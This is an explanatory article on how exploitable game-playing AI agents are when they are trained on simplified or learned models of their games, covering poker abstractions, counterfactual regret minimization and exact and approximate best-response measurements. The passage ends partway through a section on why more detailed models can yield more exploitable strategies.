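# How Exploitable Are AI Agents Trained on Simplified Models of Their Environment?

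## Games, simplified models and the definition of exploitability

Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses against the opponent best suited to beat it. Researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence use it mainly for two-player games in which one side wins what the other loses. It matters a great deal for agents that did not train in the real game. Poker, like most environments outside the laboratory, has far more situations than a computer can work through, so developers build a smaller version, compute or train the agent's strategy there, and then use the agent in the original game. The smaller version may treat similar situations as one, lack some legal moves, or be a model that a neural network has learned from recorded play. An opponent in the original game can use every distinction and move that the smaller version lacks.

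Most of the evidence comes from poker, which has short, exact rules and hidden information. Its variants range from toy games with six cards to games too large for any computer to store. Since 2006, research groups have used the Annual Computer Poker Competition to play agents built from simplified games against each other.

### Games as trees

Game theorists describe a game that unfolds over time as a tree, which they call the extensive form. Each node is a history, the full sequence of actions from the start of the game to that point. Chance counts as an extra player with fixed probabilities, so a deal of cards or a roll of dice is also an action. At each history before the end of the game, the rules determine who moves next and which actions that player may choose. At an end point, each player receives a payoff. A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero at every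 end point.

This is enough for chess and Go, but a poker player cannot see the opponent's cards and so cannot tell some histories apart. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, describes how information sets handle this. An information set groups the game states that the player to move cannot distinguish, and the player must act the same way in all of them. For example, a player who opens the betting with two kings is in a single information set of 1,225 histories, one for each pair of cards the opponent may hold.

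A game has perfect recall if players never forget what they have seen and done. Real games normally have it. A designer can also draw a game's information sets so that a player forgets an earlier observation, which gives the game imperfect recall. This is a defect for the theory, but designers of simplified games sometimes choose it to save memory.

A strategy assigns a probability to every legal action at each information set. Textbooks call this a behavioural strategy if the player draws an action separately at each decision, and a mixed strategy if the player draws one complete plan at random before the game. The two are equivalent under perfect recall. Randomness is essential in rock-paper-scissors (a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0), where a player who always plays the same hand loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. The game can also be written as a tree in which player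 2 moves after player 1 but has only one information set, because player 1's choice is hidden.

### Best response, equilibrium and the value of a game

Fix player 2's strategy, σ₂, and let player 1 know it. Player 1 now faces an ordinary optimisation problem, and any strategy that solves it is a best response. With u₁ for player 1's expected payoff, the best response earns

b₁(σ₂) = max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

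Knowing σ₂ means knowing how often the opponent bets with each possible hand, but not which hand the opponent holds. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, keep to this limit when they train programs to approximate a best response. Their search draws the hidden cards at random from the hands that the opponent's past actions make likely, because a search that used the real cards would rely on information that the rules hide from the player.

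A player usually does not know the other's strategy, so one approach is to prepare for the worst case. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) illustrates this with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the reply, while the other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to a single one, so a player preparing for the worst case chooses the first. Another approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating alone.

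In two-player zero-sum games these approaches lead to the same strategies. The minimax theorem states that

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = v.

The left side is what player 1 can secure by committing to a strategy before the opponent responds. On the right, player 2 commits first. Rock-paper-scissors shows why the theorem needs randomness. If both players had to choose a fixed hand, whoever committed first would lose, so the left side would be −1 and the right side 1. If players can randomise, both sides are 0, which each player can secure by choosing each hand with probability 1/3. The number v is the game value.

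A game's value to a player need not be zero. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the second player has an advantage from acting later. But the values of the two seats cancel if an agent plays each equally often, so an agent with an equilibrium strategy for each seat cannot lose on average against any opponent. Schmid gives this guarantee as the main attraction of equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games. It does not hold with three or more players. Equilibrium strategies also do not earn the most against weak opponents. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012), a paper on modelling opponents in poker, calls the equilibrium view pessimistic because preparing for an optimal opponent means passing up the profit from ordinary mistakes.

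Most of the poker agents below come from counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the algorithm of Zinkevich and colleagues. Two copies of a program play each other over many iterations. For each action at each information set, the algorithm keeps a running total of regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. It weights each regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would have allowed the player to reach that information set if the player had tried to, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". In the next iteration, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret, or at random if none is positive. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret over the whole game is at most the sum of these local regrets, and that the average regret over T iterations shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In a zero-sum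 game, once both players' average regret is below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. This result applies only to the average over all iterations, and the last iteration's strategy may be poor. The proof also assumes perfect recall.

### Three poker games

Heads-up Texas hold'em is the two-player form of the poker game. Before the deal, one player pays a forced bet called the big blind and the other pays half as much, the small blind. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer then turns up five public cards, first three together and then one at a time. A round of betting follows the private deal and each of the three public deals. A player may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise.

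Heads-up limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet and allows at most four bets per round. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted 3.162 × 10¹⁷ game states and 3.194 × 10¹⁴ information sets, though earlier papers give 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Merging the information sets that differ only in the names of the suits loses nothing and leaves 1.380 × 10¹³. Johanson estimated that a standard CFR program would still need 523 terabytes of memory. In 2015, after more than 900 CPU years of computation, the program Cepheus nevertheless came close enough to an equilibrium for its developers to call the game essentially solved.

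In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to all the chips he has. In the version that the competition adopted in 2010, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. Johanson counted 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ game states and 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets in this version. A strategy with a separate entry for each information set would be too large to store, so every agent for this game relies on some simplification.

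Leduc hold'em is small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) give the rules in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player pays one chip and receives one private card, and after a round of betting the dealer turns up one public card for a second round. A player who pairs the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. In the limit version, bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, object that Leduc rewards great precision at a handful of recurring information sets, whereas an agent in a large game has to play well in situations it never met in training. They released exact calculations for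 four games with tens of billions of nodes, more than a million times as many as Leduc has.

Papers report hold'em results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). Older papers write mb/h or mb/g, and some count in thousandths of a small bet, which equals a big blind in limit hold'em. The baseline for all later figures is a player who folds every hand, losing half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, or 750 mbb/h on average. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) cites a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h. Because of luck, a player who is 10 mbb/h better than another needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead, according to Zinkevich and colleagues.

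The Leduc figures use a different scale. Waugh and colleagues report them in thousandths of a small bet, where a small bet is two chips in the limit game and one chip in the no-limit game. A player who always folds loses the one-chip ante, or 500 on this scale in limit Leduc and 1,000 in no-limit.

### Abstracting, solving and lifting

An abstraction is a smaller game made from a larger one. Waugh and colleagues define it by two operations. Information abstraction merges information sets, so the player must act the same way in situations that the full game distinguishes. Action abstraction removes legal moves, so a strategy from the abstract game plays them with probability zero. A designer can combine the two operations and apply a different abstraction to each player.

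The limit hold'em abstraction of Zinkevich and colleagues is a typical case of merging. They scored each hand by the expected square of its chance of winning, which favours hands that may become either very good or very bad, and sorted the starting hands by score into ten equal buckets. In each of the three later rounds, they divided every bucket into ten new ones by the updated score. The player sees the sequence of bucket numbers instead of the cards. This reduced the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 5.73 × 10⁷ without changing the betting. Because the sequence preserves earlier bucket numbers, the abstract game has perfect recall. An imperfect-recall design drops the earlier numbers and uses the memory for finer distinctions in the current round. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR on both kinds of design, although the proof for CFR covers only perfect recall.

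*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes the method behind the three best no-limit programs of the 2016 competition. Developers first build an abstract game that groups hands into buckets and, through action abstraction, allows only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. They then approximate an equilibrium of that game, in most cases with a variant of CFR. The last step, lifting, carries the strategy back to the full game. During a hand, the program finds the bucket that contains its cards, matches the actual betting to the most similar sequence in the abstract game, looks up the probabilities there, and converts the chosen action into chips. An opponent's bet whose size is missing from the abstract game is called an off-tree action. The rule that maps it to a size in the abstract game is called action translation.

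The abstraction usually restricts both players. CFR then finds a strategy that is safe against opponents who merge the same hands and bet the same few amounts, but the calculation does not protect it against other opponents. Waugh and colleagues found cases in Leduc where a finer abstraction made the lifted strategy more exploitable, although developers had long assumed that finer abstractions would remove this weakness.

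Learned models are simplifications in the same sense. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) presents LAMIR, an algorithm that learns a model of a two-player game from complete records of play and then plans with it, without access to the rules. One part of the model turns a player's observations into a compact internal state. A second predicts the next internal states, the payoff and whether the game is over, and a third predicts the legal moves. To limit the computation needed for planning, LAMIR allows each player only a limited number of abstract information sets for any given state of public knowledge, and it assigns each real information set to the closest of them. This is information abstraction with a learned measure of similarity instead of one based on poker expertise. In hold'em, the paper's example, a few abstract sets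 would have to represent 1,326 private hands.

A learned model can also predict payoffs, transitions or legal moves incorrectly. In small games, LAMIR recovered the exact structure of the game when it had enough capacity, and a useful approximation when it had less. A hand-written simulator is also a simplified model, with fewer states or possible actions than the environment it imitates. The definition of exploitability applies in all these cases, but exploitability is harder to measure when the full environment has no explicit rules from which to compute a best response.

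### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy for one seat is the game value minus the payoff that the strategy earns against a best response:

ε₁(σ₁) = v − min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy is part of an equilibrium. For player 2, whose value is −v, the same definition gives ε₂(σ₂) = b₁(σ₂) − v.

In a large game nobody knows v, so researchers evaluate an agent in both seats, playing σ₁ in the first and σ₂ in the second. Adding the two exploitabilities cancels v and leaves b₂(σ₁) + b₁(σ₂), the total that a best responder wins across the two seats. Half of that sum is the agent's exploitability per hand, which Johanson and colleagues report for hold'em and Rudolph and colleagues use for their four games.

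Another common measure is NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game it equals the same sum, b₂(σ₁) + b₁(σ₂), because the players' current payoffs cancel. NashConv is therefore twice the average exploitability, and comparisons between papers have to account for that factor. Timbers and colleagues list a NashConv of 1.5 big blinds for the player who always folds, which is the usual 750 mbb/h per seat.

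Suppose developers train an agent to play rock-paper-scissors in a model of the game that lacks scissors. In the model, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so a competent learner ends up playing paper every time. No opponent in the model can do better than draw, so the agent's exploitability there is 0. In the full game, an opponent can play scissors and win every round. Both games have a value of 0, but the agent's payoff against this opponent is −1, so its exploitability is 1, the highest the game allows.

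Other strategies come out as follows.

| Strategy | Exploitability in the model | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Half rock, half paper | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One third rock, two thirds paper | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 |
| One third each | not available | 0 |

An agent that switches from playing paper two thirds of the time to playing only paper improves on every test its developers can run inside the model, but its exploitability in the full game triples, from 1/3 to 1. The table also shows how much of this loss comes from each of two causes. Without scissors, the agent's best strategy in the full game is to play rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, and it would have learned this strategy if its training opponent had been allowed to play scissors. The agent's own missing move therefore accounts for a loss of 1/3, and the other 2/3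 comes from training against an opponent that also lacked scissors.

Exploitability in the abstract game and exploitability in the full game are easy to confuse in the poker literature because both are reported in the same unit. Zinkevich and colleagues reported that their largest strategy was exploitable for 2.2 mbb/h within its own abstract game, which means that CFR had nearly solved that game. Nobody could calculate how much a limit hold'em strategy would lose to an unrestricted opponent in the full game until Johanson and colleagues found a faster method. They tested several strategies, including an abstract-game equilibrium from Polaris, a program that had played human professionals in 2008, and found that its exploitability in the full game was 235 mbb/h.

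Match results measure how a program does against particular opponents, which may never try the play that would hurt it most. In the 2010 limit competition, Hyperborean.IRO lost to the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, by 3 mbb/h, with a margin of error of 2. Yet Johanson and colleagues put the exploitability of Hyperborean.IRO at 135 mbb/h and that of Rockhopper at 300. PULPO, at 399, won the event that rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Match results can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. Lisý and Bowling found a larger gap between match results and exploitability in no-limit hold'em, with top programs that differed by tiny fractions of a blind per hand in competition but were exploitable for several blinds per hand.

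Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard an exploit is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one line of play with a program that always resigns. A best responder beats both every time, so they are equally exploitable, although the first may go undefeated for years and the second loses even to a beginner. They suggest supplementing the worst-case figure with the amount of training an adversary needs before it starts to win. In poker, Johanson and colleagues likewise doubted that an adversary could win the full 135 mbb/h from Hyperborean.IRO, the least exploitable program they had found, without knowing its complete strategy in advance.

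## How the worst case is measured

Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only if a computer can work through the whole game in some condensed form. In larger games, they measure how much a less than perfect adversary wins against the program. A program that loses 3,000 mbb/h to such an adversary is exploitable for at least 3,000 mbb/h. If the program loses nothing, it may be hard to exploit, or the adversary may not have been good enough.

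### The exact best response

The textbook method works backwards from the end of the game. Take an end point of a poker hand and call the player who computes the best response R. R knows its own cards but not the opponent's, so it needs the probability that the opponent would have arrived there with each possible hand. That is the probability of the deal multiplied by the probability of each action the opponent took on the way. Johanson and colleagues call the results reach probabilities. If R holds hand i, the end point is worth

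V(i) = sum over opponent hands j of π(j) · u(i, j),

where π(j) is the reach probability of hand j and u(i, j) is R's payoff when the two hands meet. The calculation then moves back towards the deal. Where chance or the opponent acts, it adds up the values of the branches, since the reach probabilities already contain the weights. Where R acts, it takes the largest value. The number that arrives at the start of the game is what a best response earns, and one pass for each seat gives the exploitability.

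This method visits each game state once. Johanson and colleagues put the number of states in limit hold'em at 9.17 × 10¹⁷, and visiting them all would take ten years at three billion states per second. They reduced the time to about a day without approximation.

Johanson and colleagues' main idea was to walk through a smaller tree, made of public states. A public state is a situation as seen by an onlooker who knows the bets and the public cards but no private hands, and there are far fewer public states than game states. At each one, the calculation handles all of R's hands together. It passes down a list of reach probabilities, one for each hand the opponent may hold, and returns a list of values, one for each hand R may hold. When R has to act, the calculation picks the best action separately for each of R's hands. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the program looks up the opponent's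 strategy once per public state instead of up to 1,326 times, which matters when the strategy fills many gigabytes on a disk. They estimated that the change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

They also found a quicker way to evaluate a showdown. With all five public cards on the table, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, so comparing every hand of one player with every hand of the other takes more than a million comparisons. But the payoff depends only on which hand is stronger, so the program can sort the hands by strength and go through R's hands from weakest to strongest, keeping running totals of the reach probabilities of weaker, equal and stronger opposing hands. Moving to R's next hand only shifts the boundaries between these groups. The program must also exclude opposing hands that contain either of R's two cards. It subtracts all hands with the first card and all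 hands with the second, then adds back the hand that contains both, because it has subtracted that hand twice. In hold'em this evaluation ran 7.7 times faster than the pairwise comparison.

Deals that differ only in the names of the suits need one calculation, provided that the tested program plays them all alike. This made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The rest of the gain came from processing parts of the tree in parallel. Seven betting sequences lead to the second round, and 1,755 different sets of three public cards can follow each, which makes 12,285 separate subgames per seat and 24,570 in all. Each subgame took about 4.5 minutes, for a total of 76 days of processor time, or just over one day on 72 processors.

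### Exact results in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues applied the method to more than three dozen strategies, including seven programs from the 2010 competition whose developers cooperated. Both result columns are in mbb/h. The first gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, with a 95% margin of error.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
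| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | n/a | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four programs finished within 9 mbb/h of Rockhopper, and the exploitability of these five programs ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/h. PULPO is a special case because its developers had not tried to approximate an equilibrium. They gave it a strategy without randomness, accepting higher exploitability to win more from weak opponents.

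The exact figures for some trivial strategies give a sense of scale. A player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/h, one who always raises for 3,698, and one who tosses a coin between calling and raising for 2,407. The competition programs were much less exploitable, but even the best of them could lose more than two and a half times what a professional hopes to win.

Cepheus, the 2015 program that essentially solved limit hold'em, had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/h. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, confirmed the figure with the 2011 method. They had computed the strategy in the full game with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, so it had no gaps from abstraction for an opponent to exploit. They set the threshold for "essentially solved" at 1 mbb/h by imagining a person who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12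 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, so luck alone can shift the lifetime average by about 1 mbb/h. Against a program less exploitable than that, even this player would have more than a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

A low exact figure in the full game is the strongest evidence available, since it holds against every opponent, including ones nobody has written yet. But it is only an upper limit on losses and does not show how much the program will win. Bowling and colleagues had Cepheus play earlier programs from the University of Alberta over a million hands, each dealt twice with the seats swapped.

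| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |

A best response would have won more than ten times as much from each of these programs as Cepheus did, because Cepheus profits only from mistakes that lose against its fixed strategy. The 2009 program was the most exploitable of the four, yet it did slightly better against Cepheus than its predecessor did. The 2009 program's developers had solved the abstract game in separate fragments to fit in more detail, a technique that doesn't guarantee worst-case performance.

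Human visitors to the Cepheus website lost more to it than these programs did. Bowling and colleagues sorted the 821 users who had played at least 500 hands by their results in half of their games, then measured their losses in the other half. The best fifth lost 87 mbb/h. So a program can be exploitable for hundreds of mbb/h and still lose less to near-perfect play than most people do.

The exact method needs the program's action probabilities in every situation, so it is impractical for slow programs even in limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues could not calculate the exploitability of PsOpti4, a program from 2003, because it takes too long to act. The method is not feasible for no-limit hold'em.

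### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling designed local best response (LBR) for no-limit programs. LBR is an adversary that sits down at the table and plays. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to all private hands that the opponent could hold. After every action a that the opponent takes in public state s, it applies Bayes' rule:

π(h) ← π(h) · σ(s, h, a), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

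Here σ(s, h, a) is the probability that the opponent's strategy takes this action with hand h. LBR has access to that strategy, so it can compute the exact probability of each hand the opponent might hold. It also uses its own exact cards, whereas the opponent may treat its hand as identical to the others in a large bucket.

LBR then chooses its own action with a simple forecast. It assumes that the opponent may fold in reply, and that otherwise both players check or call until the end. Folding counts as zero. Let w be the probability of winning at showdown against the estimated hands, averaged over all public cards still to come. Calling is worth

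U(call) = w · pot − (1 − w) · asked,

where "asked" is the number of chips LBR must add to stay in. For a bet or raise of a further a chips, LBR first works out the probability f that the opponent folds. It then removes the folding hands from its estimate and recomputes the chance of winning, w′, against those that remain:

U(a) = f · pot + (1 − f) · [w′ · (pot + a) − (1 − w′) · (asked + a)].

LBR picks the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

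Suppose LBR holds a middling hand and the opponent is equally likely to hold a better or a worse one. The opponent then calls a bet, which its strategy does with every better hand and a quarter of the worse ones. Better hands now have a weight of 1/2 and worse hands 1/8, which gives probabilities of 80% and 20%. The last public card changes nothing, the pot contains 100 chips, and LBR is first to act. Checking risks no more chips and wins the pot one time in five, so it is worth 20 chips. Suppose also that the opponent's strategy would fold 70% of the time to a bet of 100 chips, giving up all the worse hands and five eighths of the better ones. Betting would then win the pot 70% of the time and lose 100 chips otherwise, so it is worth 70 − 30 = 40 chips, and LBR bluffs under the formula.

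LBR makes only legal moves and cannot see the opponent's cards, so it is a strategy for the full game and cannot win more on average than a best response. Its average winnings over both seats are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. The same is true of any adversary that follows the rules, however crude its forecast.

Lisý and Bowling tested LBR on an opponent that always calls. The best counter-strategy is to wait for the last card and then bet everything on any hand more likely to win than not, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand with stacks of 200. When LBR could bet in every round, it won 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead and sometimes fell behind later. When the researchers made it check or call in the first two rounds, it won 49.

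They then tested two University of Alberta programs from 2013 and 2014 and the second- and third-placed programs of the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested because its developers could not support a test in time. The last column of the table shows another program, which played with stacks of 100 big blinds. Its model of the game merges no hands but includes only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and bet everything. The figures are LBR's winnings in mbb/h, with 95% margins of error between 37 and 163.

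| Actions open to LBR | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | No merged hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold or call, folding only in last two rounds | 1,006 | 608 | 496 | 390 | −819 |
| Also pot-size and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| The program's own bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,743 | 4,789 | unknown | unknown | −536 |
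| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

All four competition programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/h in at least one setting, over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the 2016 competition, but Act1 lost less to LBR.

Timbers and colleagues point out, in their criticism of LBR, that it can do worse when it has more options, whereas a true best response never does because it can ignore the new ones. With 56 bet sizes in every round, LBR won 619 mbb/h from Hyperborean 2013, compared with 1,048 when it could only fold or call. It did worse with more bet sizes because its forecast ignores later betting, which leads it to make large bets before it has learned much about the opponent's hand, or to make the opponent fold while the pot is still small. Each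 setting gives a valid lower bound, so the highest figure in a column is the most informative.

The program without merged hands shows that LBR's lower bound can fall far below the exact figure. Its game was small enough for Lisý and Bowling to compute a full best response restricted to the same four actions, which won 90 mbb/h. LBR with those four actions lost 536 mbb/h. That result alone might have suggested that the program was unbeatable within its own betting scheme. The exact figure was also misleadingly low, because it covered only opponents who kept to the four actions. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403 mbb/h, and a version with five sizes (the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in) won 1,849.

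Lisý and Bowling conclude that the competition programs lose considerably more from merging hands than from leaving out bet sizes. When LBR uses only sizes from the program's own abstract game, the program never has to translate a bet. Any loss must then come from merged hands or from an abstract game that the developers had not fully solved, which Lisý and Bowling considered unlikely for recent programs. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/h under this restriction. When LBR could use 56 sizes, it won no more from Hyperborean 2014 and only about 300 mbb/h more from the 2013 program.

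The first part of this argument is sound, and it shows that merged hands alone cost these programs several blinds per hand. The comparison with bet sizes is weaker, because it subtracts one lower bound from another. A better adversary might find extra profit in 56 bet sizes where LBR finds none. Slumbot's measured loss even fell, from 4,020 to 3,763. For the program without merged hands, the causes are reversed. At most 90 mbb/h of its loss arises within its own betting scheme, and more than 2,300 comes from bets outside it. Developers must divide limited memory between cards and bets, and the larger loss is likely to appear wherever they saved more memory. Lisý and Bowling expected that neither choice would produce a program close to equilibrium in the full no-limit game.

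LBR is fast enough for routine use. A thousand hands took between half an hour and eight hours, depending on the number of bet sizes. It also works on programs that compute part of their strategy during play, as long as they can output their probabilities for every hand they might hold. But its forecast is specific to poker.

### Training an adversary

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker forecast with one that the adversary learns. Once the agent's strategy is frozen, the agent is part of the adversary's environment, like the shuffled deck, so any reinforcement learning method can be used to search for the best way to play against it. They call their version approximate best response (ABR).

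ABR follows the design of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi. A neural network proposes moves and estimates the value of a position. Before each move, ABR uses the network to simulate many continuations (800 in the poker and dice experiments), drawing the hidden cards at random. It then trains the network to propose the moves the search selected and to predict the actual results of the games. The procedure does not depend on the rules of a particular game, and its result is again a lower bound.

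In small games, ABR's estimate can be compared with the exact value. In Leduc, a player who acts at random has a NashConv of 4.74 chips. ABR found 4.72 when it stored a separate value for each situation, but only 4.07 (86%) with a neural network. In Liar's Dice, the network version found 94%. Timbers and colleagues also trained an agent with A2C, a standard learning method, and ABR recovered 93% of its NashConv in Leduc and 97% in Liar's Dice. This agent was slightly more exploitable than random play. In Leduc, a near-equilibrium strategy won only 30% as much from it as a best response would have.

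Timbers and colleagues then compared ABR with LBR on three simple hold'em strategies. Their figures are in big blinds, summed over both seats. The paper calls the game no-limit in one place and limit in another, but the figures appear to be for limit, because the exact value for always calling is twice the 1,163 mbb/h that Johanson and colleagues computed for limit hold'em.

| Strategy | Exact value | LBR | ABR |
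|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Act at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

LBR does well against the player who always calls because its forecast happens to be correct for that player. ABR does far better against random play, where planning several moves ahead helps. Neither method consistently gives a tighter bound, even on opponents this weak.

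In chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero agents in the full game and tested ABR against them. In chess, ABR learned to beat the agent after 50,000 training steps, but not after 100,000 or more. Without search, the agent could not beat the lowest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program, and with search it could not get past level 5. Timbers and colleagues think ABR failed because it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. A trained adversary may therefore fail to find weaknesses in an agent that existing programs beat easily.

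The Go agent was much stronger, and its network alone won every game against two established programs. ABR still found a way to beat it however much search the agent used, although more search made the exploit take longer to find. The ABR player kept playing until the board was nearly full and then induced the agent to pass, which ended the game in a position the agent had rated as a certain win. The position was a loss under the software's scoring rules, but the exploit would fail under the human convention of removing dead stones, which would have given the agent the game. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the agent had met such positions only at the very start of its training and had forgotten that passing there loses.

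Such an adversary requires a lot of computation. Each large experiment used 68 of Google's machine-learning processors for a day. In Leduc, ABR took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation does in 30 millionths of a second, and Timbers and colleagues recommend the exact calculation wherever possible.

### Measurement since 2025

Exploitability can now be calculated exactly for more games. The final version of the benchmark by Rudolph and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, covers five. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex on a nine-cell board. The players in these four cannot see each other's moves, and each game has between 19 and 29 billion states. The fifth is a version of Liar's Dice with 236 million states. Rudolph and colleagues keep a strategy in memory as a list of one player's own observations and actions, of which there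 are only millions, and generate the payoffs as needed. Calculating exact exploitability takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on an ordinary computer.

Rudolph and colleagues used this speed to compare seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs. Simple policy gradient methods make an action more likely when it has led to a good result. Many researchers had believed they were unsuitable for games with hidden information, where they can cycle through strategies without settling. More elaborate methods imitate algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium, for example by training each new strategy to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. In the benchmark, none of the elaborate methods did better than the three simple ones, and most did clearly worse. Direct matches gave a similar ranking, unlike in the 2010 poker competition. Rudolph and colleagues do not regard the question as settled, because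 four of their games resemble each other, they tested only one version of each elaborate method, and they stopped all runs after ten million steps, when the agents were probably still improving.

Later work has also measured exploitability exactly in games of this size. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a learning method whose agents are at least 15% less exploitable than those of competing methods in games more than 10,000 times as large as Leduc. For still larger games, it uses matches instead.

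All these agents learned in the full game, so their exploitability reflects imperfect learning and not a simplified model. *NashDreamer* (2026) applies the same kind of measurement to an agent trained in a learned model of a game. Its evaluation takes the trained network's action probabilities at every information set of the true game and computes a best response using the true rules and chance probabilities. The test does not use the learned model to compute the best response, so errors in that model cannot mask the agent's exploitability.

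Kubíček and Lisý test their algorithm LAMIR in three stages to separate the sources of error. They first merge information sets in the original game tree as the learned model does, solve the resulting game, and measure the solution's exploitability in the original game. They then repeat this with a tree generated by the model, which adds any errors in how it predicts play will unfold. Finally, they measure the complete algorithm, which also stops its search early and estimates the rest. In the bidding game Oshi-Zumo, up to 625 information sets can share the same public knowledge, but five abstract ones were enough to represent the game without loss.

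In the largest games, some form of adversary is still the only option. *NashPG* (2025) describes a common procedure, in which a new opponent is trained from scratch to beat the frozen agent at each stage of the agent's development. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, still used LBR for a no-limit hold'em program that played level with a recent version of Slumbot over 900,000 hands. For other games they trained an opponent. The estimated exploitability was negative for some strategies in Blotto, a game about dividing resources, so the trained opponent must have played worse against them than an equilibrium strategy would have.

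*PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies the idea of LBR to competitive Pokémon battles. The adversary sees the agent's strategy at every decision and picks the best reply according to a fixed evaluation. It plays 256 battles, and a win rate above 50% for the adversary indicates a weakness in the agent. The paper also measures the agent inside the reduced game that it solves at each decision. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, a best response gains only 0.0004 per decision if the agent randomises as its solution prescribes, but 0.117 if the agent always picks the action with the highest probability. The agent played its test matches the second way, so the nearly perfect solution to the reduced game does not describe how it actually played. *PokaiTrainer* acknowledges that the 0.0004 figure also excludes losses from moves that the reduced game omits and from errors in the network that evaluates its final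 positions.

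## Why a more detailed model can give a more exploitable strategy

A more detailed model can give a more exploitable strategy, although poker researchers assumed for a long time that more detail made their agents safer. Better algorithms and more memory let them solve larger abstract games almost every year. They reasoned that a more detailed model resembles the full game more closely, so its equilibrium should be closer to an equilibrium of the full game and leave less for a best responder to win.

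Waugh (2009), in *Abstraction in Large Extensive Games*, cites several papers that state this assumption and reports finding none that questioned it. Results in poker seemed to confirm it. The team that solved the largest abstract game had, roughly speaking, won the poker competition every year, and between 2003 and 2008 the best programs went from competing with strong amateurs to beating top professionals.

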